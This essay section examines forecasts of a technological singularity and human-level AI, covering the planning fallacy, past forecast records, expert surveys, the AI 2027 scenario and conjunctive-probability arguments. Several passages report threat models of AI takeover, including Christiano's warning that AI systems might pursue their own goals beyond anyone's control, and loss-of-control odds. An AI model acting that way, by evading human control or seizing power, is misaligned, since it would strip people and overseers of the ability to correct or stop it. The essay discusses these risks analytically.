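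The objection that forecasters treat their conditions as settled fails against such writers, who had the critics' point in mind from the start. They leave open how likely their conditions are to hold, but readers easily forget this. People who repeat a careful argument may therefore treat its conditions as met, even if its author did not.

Detailed scenarios make the slide especially easy. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus grants that the scenario is conceivable but stresses that it is one of many. He objects that it opens by predicting an impact greater than the Industrial Revolution's without giving references or measurements. Kokotajlo's team did present the story as a scenario, but a reader who has followed its dates and characters for fifty pages may no longer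 notice how many of its events could have gone differently.

### Good outcomes taken for granted

Someone can doubt every published date for a singularity and still assume that it would be wonderful if it came. Altman is currently the most prominent person accused of assuming this. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, quote him as saying on a podcast in July that the singularity would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only days earlier.

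Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says the central thesis of Altman's 2025 essay on the "gentle" singularity is that AI is all upside. This is a little unfair, because Altman wrote that developers had to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he presented this as a step in a plan and said little about what would happen if it failed.

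Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, quotes a better example of the fault. Asked about climate change, Altman said that "once we have a really powerful superintelligence", dealing with it would not be particularly difficult. By saying "once", Altman assumes that superintelligence will arrive, and he also assumes that it will help us. Horgan objects that the data centres behind AI already use large amounts of energy and water, so the promise of a future solution excuses present damage. His objection would hold even if Altman proved right about what superintelligence can do, because the harm done in the meantime would still count.

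An article in UnHerd describes Kurzweil as equally optimistic about the pace of change and its results. But Kurzweil (2005) devotes a chapter to the dangers, including engineered viruses, self-replicating nanobots and hostile AI. He proposes defences against the first two, and concedes that no purely technical measure can guarantee protection from a hostile machine more intelligent than its makers. He concludes that the benefits will probably outweigh the harm. Critics who find his defences weak have to argue against them rather than claim that he ignored the dangers.

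Vinge was less optimistic than the objection implies. In his 1993 essay he wrote that, despite his technological optimism, he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. In his 2005 slides he called the singularity "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism" and suggested people's treatment of animals as a nightmarish guide to how superhuman machines might treat people.

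Yudkowsky once assumed a good outcome, so he at first wanted to speed up the singularity. He believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He later concluded that a machine can be very good at achieving any goal, and that its intelligence doesn't necessarily make it care what happens to people. He grew more worried over the following decades, and in 2025 he and Soares argued in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

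Yudkowsky remains confident that machines can far surpass people, so a critic can still ask whether he underestimates the obstacles. But he now hopes for obstacles, and if governments agreed to halt the largest training runs, he would see it as something finally going right, even though someone forecasting a date would count it as a setback.

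## How have past forecasts fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

Critics accuse forecasters of giving best-case dates. Psychologists have tested whether people predict this way, on much smaller tasks than building a superhuman computer.

### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They distinguished two ways of predicting how long a task will take: working through its steps (the inside view) and looking at how long similar tasks have taken (the outside view). People usually take the inside view of their own work, and their plans rarely allow for the illnesses or strikes that later delay it.

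In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their nearly finished theses. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
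| Realistic estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | – |

The realistic estimate was only six and a half days later than the best case, and about three weeks too early. The true average was even longer than 55.5 days, because that figure leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later. When asked for a realistic date, the students gave roughly the date on which they would finish if everything went right, which is close to the habit that the objection describes.

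The estimates were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when participants had to connect their past experience with their prediction. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite mistake and expected the work to take longer than it did. People who judge AI laboratories from outside could make the same mistake.

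Large projects overrun as well. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg compares a new project with a sample of similar ones and corrects its estimate by their typical error, a method that *Planning for the planning fallacy* traces to Kahneman's work. In their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 8.5 per cent of the projects in a database of more than 16,000 met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. On average, nuclear power stations cost 120 per cent more than planned and computing projects 73 per cent more, but solar farms only 1 per cent more. Flyvbjerg attributes this to the way a solar farm repeats one simple unit thousands of times, so its builders meet few surprises.

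### Is AI progress like a building project?

Some parts of AI progress are like these projects. Data centres, chip factories and power stations have contractors and opening dates, so a forecast that needs many of them by a certain year should allow for the usual delays. Forecasters should also allow for delays in what companies promise about their own models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

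The field as a whole differs from a single project because no one plan governs it. If one laboratory's method fails, a rival's may still work, whereas a thesis stops when its author falls ill. Kurzweil's trend lines, unlike a plan, also track measured progress, which already includes the usual delays.

How predictable progress is also depends on the kind of work. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work such as making a video game or shrinking transistors, where many people's efforts average out to a fairly predictable pace. Insight is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will prove a major conjecture. Its proof in November 2026, with the help of AI, illustrates the problem. An insight can come much sooner or much later than people expect,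 so the need for insights should widen a forecast in both directions, whereas the planning fallacy is a reason only to move it later.

Flyvbjerg's overruns are therefore useful for correcting hardware schedules, but they are a poor basis for correcting predicted dates for superhuman computers. The record of AI forecasts is more relevant to those dates.

### Dates that passed

For Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the early forecasts to read them in context. Good's forecasts slipped the most clearly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994.

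| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion around 1978 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Wrong |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take 10 years | Wrong |
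| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A supercomputer with the brain's computing power by 2010 | Early on hardware |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Open |

Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ calculations per second. Japan's Earth Simulator exceeded that speed in 2002, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came outside his range. In the same essay, he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that date has passed.

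Muehlhauser also found that popular accounts exaggerate the early hype. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. He added that people would keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service, so he may not have meant a machine with general human intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained errors such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave a range of five to 500 years.

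A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. No such machine existed by 2022, so more than half of the scientists were too optimistic, but the large minority who expected it later may still prove right.

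Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Afterwards, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed them. The common joke that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in twenty years is therefore unfair to a generation of them.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions from a collection of 257 statements about AI. More than a third put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises the predicted dates as "all over the map", with no convergence and no visible difference between experts and others. It also compares the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where leading scientists launched the field, with the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.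 Dreyfus, an outsider, turned out to be far closer to the truth, although the scientists' forecast looked more reliable by any reasonable standard of the time.

Such collections have two weaknesses. The first is that they are not a fair sample of expert opinion. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The second, more serious weakness is that until superhuman computers exist, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. We already know that a forecast of 1978 was too early, but we cannot yet tell whether a forecast of 2300 is too late. To see whether people also predict too late, we have to look at technologies that did arrive.

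### Errors of pessimism

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. *Overconfident Pessimism* attributes such errors to the mistake that Yudkowsky saw in Aaronson's essay, which is to treat not knowing how to build something as evidence that it is far off. It describes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict and then state confidently that some technology is more than fifty years off, which conflicts with the first claim even though both sound cautious.

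One reader objected that the essay picks examples to suit its argument. Five years before the first moon landing, for example, people correctly thought it was a few years away. The essay's anecdotes show only that experts can be badly wrong in this direction.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat the best players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

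Hofstadter had long considered machines that rival people possible but too distant to worry about. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent systems had overturned some of his core beliefs and that he found this traumatic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said the same year that he no longer thought such machines were 30 to 50 years or more away. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who thought superintelligence might arrive in 2027. These changes of mind are evidence that AI surprised well-informed people, but sceptics who change their minds also attract more attention than those who don't.

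Forecasting tournaments are better evidence, because participants record their predictions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear war, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. They differed on AI, where superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to advances that then happened, and experts 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2026). These figures overstate the error, because counting only events that happened makes any forecaster seem too cautious.

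The institute's newer panel of experts has been too cautious as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81 per cent and another quarter 30 per cent or less. The median forecast comes to only 4 per cent a year if spread evenly over the 15 years, yet the proof came in 2026.

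In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. A forecast of a quantity can be too high or too low, so this one avoids the selection problem in the 2022 scores.

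Todd found the same pattern over his 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have therefore erred mainly towards pessimism. Forecasts about factories or growth rates won't necessarily err the same way, because those depend on other changes besides better models.

### What researchers expect now

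In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of the answers, 29 per cent were "likely" or "quite likely", 21 per cent "about even", and 50 per cent "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the median answer was "about even", and the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of first outperforming them. Researchers thus found a slow route to superintelligence somewhat more plausible than a sudden one.

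Forecasters have changed their dates much more than their view of the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asks when machines will have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Unlike Good's date, which moved later as time passed, this one moved 19 years earlier in eight years.

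The latest survey round covers 1,580 researchers, about a tenth of those invited, and probably includes too few from the leading companies, which now publish less. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The survey's median date was 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast, and that nobody should treat 2042 as a precise estimate.

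For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, artificial general intelligence meant a system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050.

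The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, though news reports can easily turn it into "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2047. These are forecasts of human-level AI, so the odds of a superhuman computer by the same dates must be lower. Both groups leave a one in five chance that even human-level AI won't arrive this century, so they don't seem to assume that everything will go right.

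In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The middle of the forecast range has barely moved since then, but the 2026 panel is less sure that human-level AI will arrive at all.

Other researchers expect it much sooner. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought artificial general intelligence already existed. Another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The survey defined it as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a far easier standard to meet than the panel's. Only 6 per cent thought superintelligence already existed. Just over half thought artificial general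 intelligence needed a fundamental breakthrough, so even many of those who expect it soon may be counting on one.

Opinion also varies by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models and know more about the current pace of progress. They also gain from excitement about AI, and people who expect an explosion may be more likely to seek such jobs. The sample can't separate these explanations, since 182 people received an invitation and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal networks.

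### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has AI automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo called the team "highly uncertain" when he announced it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Many readers never learned that Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than the date in the title.

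FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how several of the team's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in the first months of 2026. The milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

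In a later update, the AI Futures Project explained a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the present speed-up at 2 times and the level needed for an automated coder at 20 times. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which counted from mid-2026 gives spring 2028. If the gain doubles every ten months instead, the date becomes early 2030. An error of a year or two would not be surprising, because the estimate of the present speed-up comes largely from staff surveys, which have been unreliable.

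The team also graded the scenario against events and found that they had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the forecast pace. At 75 per cent, everything takes a third longer than forecast, which is a smaller overrun than the thesis students had. Some details were wrong, such as China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. The grading covers only the early chapters, which mostly extend existing trends and come before the runaway.

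The same update contains the clearest support for the charge that the forecast dates are best-case. The team had previously implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention. It now admitted that it had not thought much about such delays, and that some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a prediction of what will actually happen also has to account for non-technical delays. The forecasters do allow for technical surprises. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model, and another member of the team cut the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

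### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he has long believed that AI would advance gradually and be made safe. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) called his timelines "relatively modest", at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Fortune (2023) quoted his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

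On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the full text. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even the American president could not stop them. He thought the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expected them to go more slowly, which would make the risk lower but still exceptionally high.

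Paul Christiano's forecast combines two claims, that extremely capable machines will arrive soon and that people will lose control of them. Only the first bears on whether a singularity is plausible. He told Dwarkesh Patel there was a "reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within that year if nobody slows down.

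His main reason is the feedback loop in AI research. In his second lecture, he said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he granted that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute. He also accepted that the current pace cannot last forever, but saw no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

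Christiano says he has no quantitative model and knows of no reference class for such an event, so he calls any figure a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. In the two months before the lectures, he also raised his odds of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds. Estimates that change so quickly with recent news could fall just as quickly if progress in 2027 disappoints.

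His one-year forecast also differs sharply from the expert panel's. The panel's 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2039 is less than 2 per cent a year, while Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of something stronger within a year. The panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic. That timing favours Christiano's forecast, but he may be overreacting to those events. If November 2027 passes without a superintelligence, that will be only mild evidence against him, and someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then give his about 40 per cent. If a superintelligence does arrive by then, the panel's forecast will lose almost all its credibility.

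## How much do many uncertain steps lower the odds?

A singularity would require several things, such as better algorithms, enough chips and no ruinous war. A forecast that comes true only if every step succeeds is called conjunctive, and it can't be more likely than its least likely step. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Someone who finds every step likely may therefore feel confident about an unlikely outcome. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, each of the ten steps would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

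### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. The great majority thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The longer statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but it sounds more like Linda.

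A plausible cause can mislead people in the same way. In July 1982, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, took part in an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average chance of 0.14 per cent that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave a chance of 0.47 per cent that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland.

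Each forecaster in this experiment saw only one version, so no individual forecaster broke the rules of probability. The group without the story may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. Stories can therefore help forecasters notice a route they had overlooked, but each added detail makes the story less probable, even if the detail makes it more convincing. A scenario such as *AI 2027* has both effects.

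Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make success look too likely compared with failure. A plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which is easy to picture, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. Their warning resembles the complaint that singularity forecasters assume everything will go right.

They found that people make fewer such errors when counting cases. When students estimated percentages of men in a health survey, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 per cent did so. A forecaster can likewise imagine 100 possible futures, count those with human-level AI by 2050, and then count how many of those also contain a runaway.

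### Nielsen's three events

In about 2010 the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's singularity into three events:

- **A:** within about 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- **B:** those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- **C:** this transforms the world beyond recognition.

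The events resemble the ladder of existence, runaway and transformation, except that A requires only human-level machines. Since C cannot happen without B, or B without A, the probability of C is

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A has happened. Nielsen then suggested how far reasonable people might differ:

| Event | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
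|---|---|---|
| A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| B, if A happens | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| C, if B happens | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

He argued that nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify an estimate near 0 or 1. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. Even the most sceptical combination gave a chance of one in 500, so he concluded that anyone who dismissed the singularity as nonsense needed a deep argument.

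One reader objected that the answer depended on how many steps Nielsen had chosen to list. The reader divided the same story into eight main steps, including that no catastrophe destroys industry, that someone has both the right software and hardware, and that nobody switches the machine off too soon. If each step has a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, the combined probability ranges from one in 100 million to 43 per cent.

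Nielsen replied that the formula is an identity, so dividing a step into parts cannot change the right answer. If the two lists disagree, some of the numbers are wrong. The reader's low figures implied that even if someone designed a working AI, there would be a 99 per cent chance that nobody ever got it running properly, which Nielsen thought no reasonable person could believe.

Nielsen is right about the formula, but the reader found a weakness in how he used it. His ranges reflect his reluctance to be very confident, and a longer list of steps would have given different bounds, so his figure of one in 500 is not a true minimum. Still, his reply offers forecasters a useful check, which is to multiply the parts of a split step back together and ask whether the resulting probability is believable.

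Another reader, citing Hanson's work on machines that can be copied, pointed out that transformation might not need a runaway. Suppose the chance of human-level machines is 50 per cent, the chance that a runaway follows is 50 per cent, and the chance that the runaway transforms the world is 60 per cent. Nielsen's formula gives 15 per cent. If human-level machines without a runaway still have a 30 per cent chance of transforming the world through sheer numbers, the total rises to 22.5 per cent.

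Evidence since then mainly affects the estimate for A. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100, the top of Nielsen's moderate range. Combining that estimate with his moderate ranges for the other two events gives a 5 to 51 per cent chance that all three happen, and the remaining uncertainty is about what such machines would do.

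### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, used a much longer list of steps. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, and do it at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Estimate |
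|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay, for example by advising people to slow down | 90% |
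| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The estimate is low mainly because of the technical and industrial steps. Their probabilities multiply to 1.1 per cent, and the five possible disruptions reduce this to 0.4 per cent. A forecaster who started at 60 per cent and applied the same estimates for the disruptions would end up at 23 per cent. Setbacks such as war and regulation can therefore lower the odds of transformative AGI a great deal, but they do not make it a remote possibility unless it already was one.

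The lowest estimate, 16 per cent for running costs, assumes that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure. In the online debate about the paper, Christiano objected that, by this measure of the brain, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Sanders accepted that the brain figure might be 10 or 100 times too high, which would raise the 16 per cent estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points but leave the paper's final estimate below 1 per cent.

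By December 2026 nobody had fully completed any of the five technical and industrial steps, but several looked likelier than they had in 2023:

- **Algorithms.** AI had solved mathematical problems that defeated the best specialists, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own office work.
- **Learning.** Developers can copy a skill to every machine once one has learned it, but training still takes far more examples than a person needs. Sanders's example was driving, which computers had learned more slowly than teenagers despite billions of dollars of investment. He thought driverless taxis across the United States by 2030, with few in other countries, would fit his forecast. In early 2026, Waymo's taxis served several American cities, so this comparison hardly changes the estimate.
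- **Cost.** A reader noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. AI can now do many more tasks cheaply, but not nearly all human work.
- **Robots.** Sanders argued that if existing robot bodies were good enough, companies would be paying people abroad a dollar an hour to control them remotely, and that hardly any did. This suggests that in 2023 better AI alone would not have been enough. Cheap robots able to do most physical jobs were still missing in 2026.
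- **Chips and power.** The world's stock of AI chips had recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply it more than a thousandfold in six years if it continued.

None of the listed disruptions had derailed AI by then. Suppose someone raised the five technical and industrial estimates to 85, 70, 50, 60 and 80 per cent and left the disruption estimates unchanged. The product would be about 5 per cent, or 9 per cent without the robot step. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's medians imply about 27 per cent by 2043, though for an easier standard that leaves out physical work. The gap may also come from how forecasters handle uncertainty in a long list of steps.

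### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most an even chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 75 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to describe a common error, in which a forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability.

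The 25 per cent is better evidence against Silver than Trump's victory, which could have happened even if 2 per cent was a good forecast. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought. People find it hard to allow for this in advance. They imagine the earlier successes but still judge the later stages by their old view of the world.

The ten-step example shows how much such errors can matter. Each row of the table makes one change to it:

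| Change | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|
| None: ten independent steps at 80% | 11% |
| Success in the first five steps raises the other five to 95% each | 25% |
| The whole problem is either easy (95% a step) or hard (65% a step), with even odds | 31% |
| Five of the steps really have a 98% chance | 30% |
| A fallback route rescues half of the failures at each step | 35% |

**Success at one step can directly help with later ones.** Better AI could help engineers design chips and robots, for example. A reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if companies had already expanded chip production massively, as an earlier step required, they would depend less on Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage to AI. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said their estimate might rely too much on where factories are today.

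**Steps can share a cause.** In the row where the problem may be easy or hard, each step still has an 80 per cent chance of success on average. But nine successes would be strong evidence that the problem was easy, and the tenth step would then have a 94 per cent chance. AI research may work like this, because the same advance can make models more capable, faster at learning and cheaper to run.

If the original 80 per cent was already the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones had worked, the first two changes are not legitimate and 11 per cent is the right answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated their probabilities this way, so a critic has to show where they failed to.

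**People avoid giving probabilities near 1.** The error is small for one step but compounds over ten. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression at about 10 per cent over 20 years, and the chance that depression doesn't derail transformative AGI at 95 per cent. This implies that about half of severe depressions would derail it. A reader saw no slowdown in research papers, patents or the size of AI models after past financial crises, and thought one in ten more realistic. That would raise the 95 per cent estimate to 99 per cent.

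Multiplying the probabilities of stages in this way is sound arithmetic, so Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, goes too far in advising against ever doing it. One participant in the 2043 debate pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each stage, and get better results than by guessing the total. But forecasters of transformative AGI can't measure each stage on thousands of cases, as a business can with its customers, so a long list of stages gives their habits more influence over the answer.

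### When a step is not necessary

The most serious objection to the 0.4 per cent estimate is that AI might arrive even if some of the steps fail. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, when the sum actually has an even chance. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips, and very capable AI could work with clumsy robots.

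Sanders answered that they had used conditional probabilities. Christiano correctly replied that this does not solve the problem. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all ten things happen, but not the chance of the outcome if it can happen in other ways. The paper's cost estimate did consider a wide range of computing needs, so it allowed for some of these trade-offs.

A related objection is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed five events that could derail AI progress but none that could speed it up. Another participant added three: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligence, and an economic boom that pays for more research. Giving each a 5 per cent chance raised the estimate from 0.4 per cent to about 14 per cent. Sanders called this addition very reasonable.

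The 5 per cent figures were only illustrative. The participant acknowledged that one piece of good luck may not be enough if AI is likely to miss 2043 by decades, while a project that would only just meet the deadline is easy to delay. But even a 1 per cent chance for each surprise gives about 3 per cent, eight times the original estimate. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on events that the list omits.

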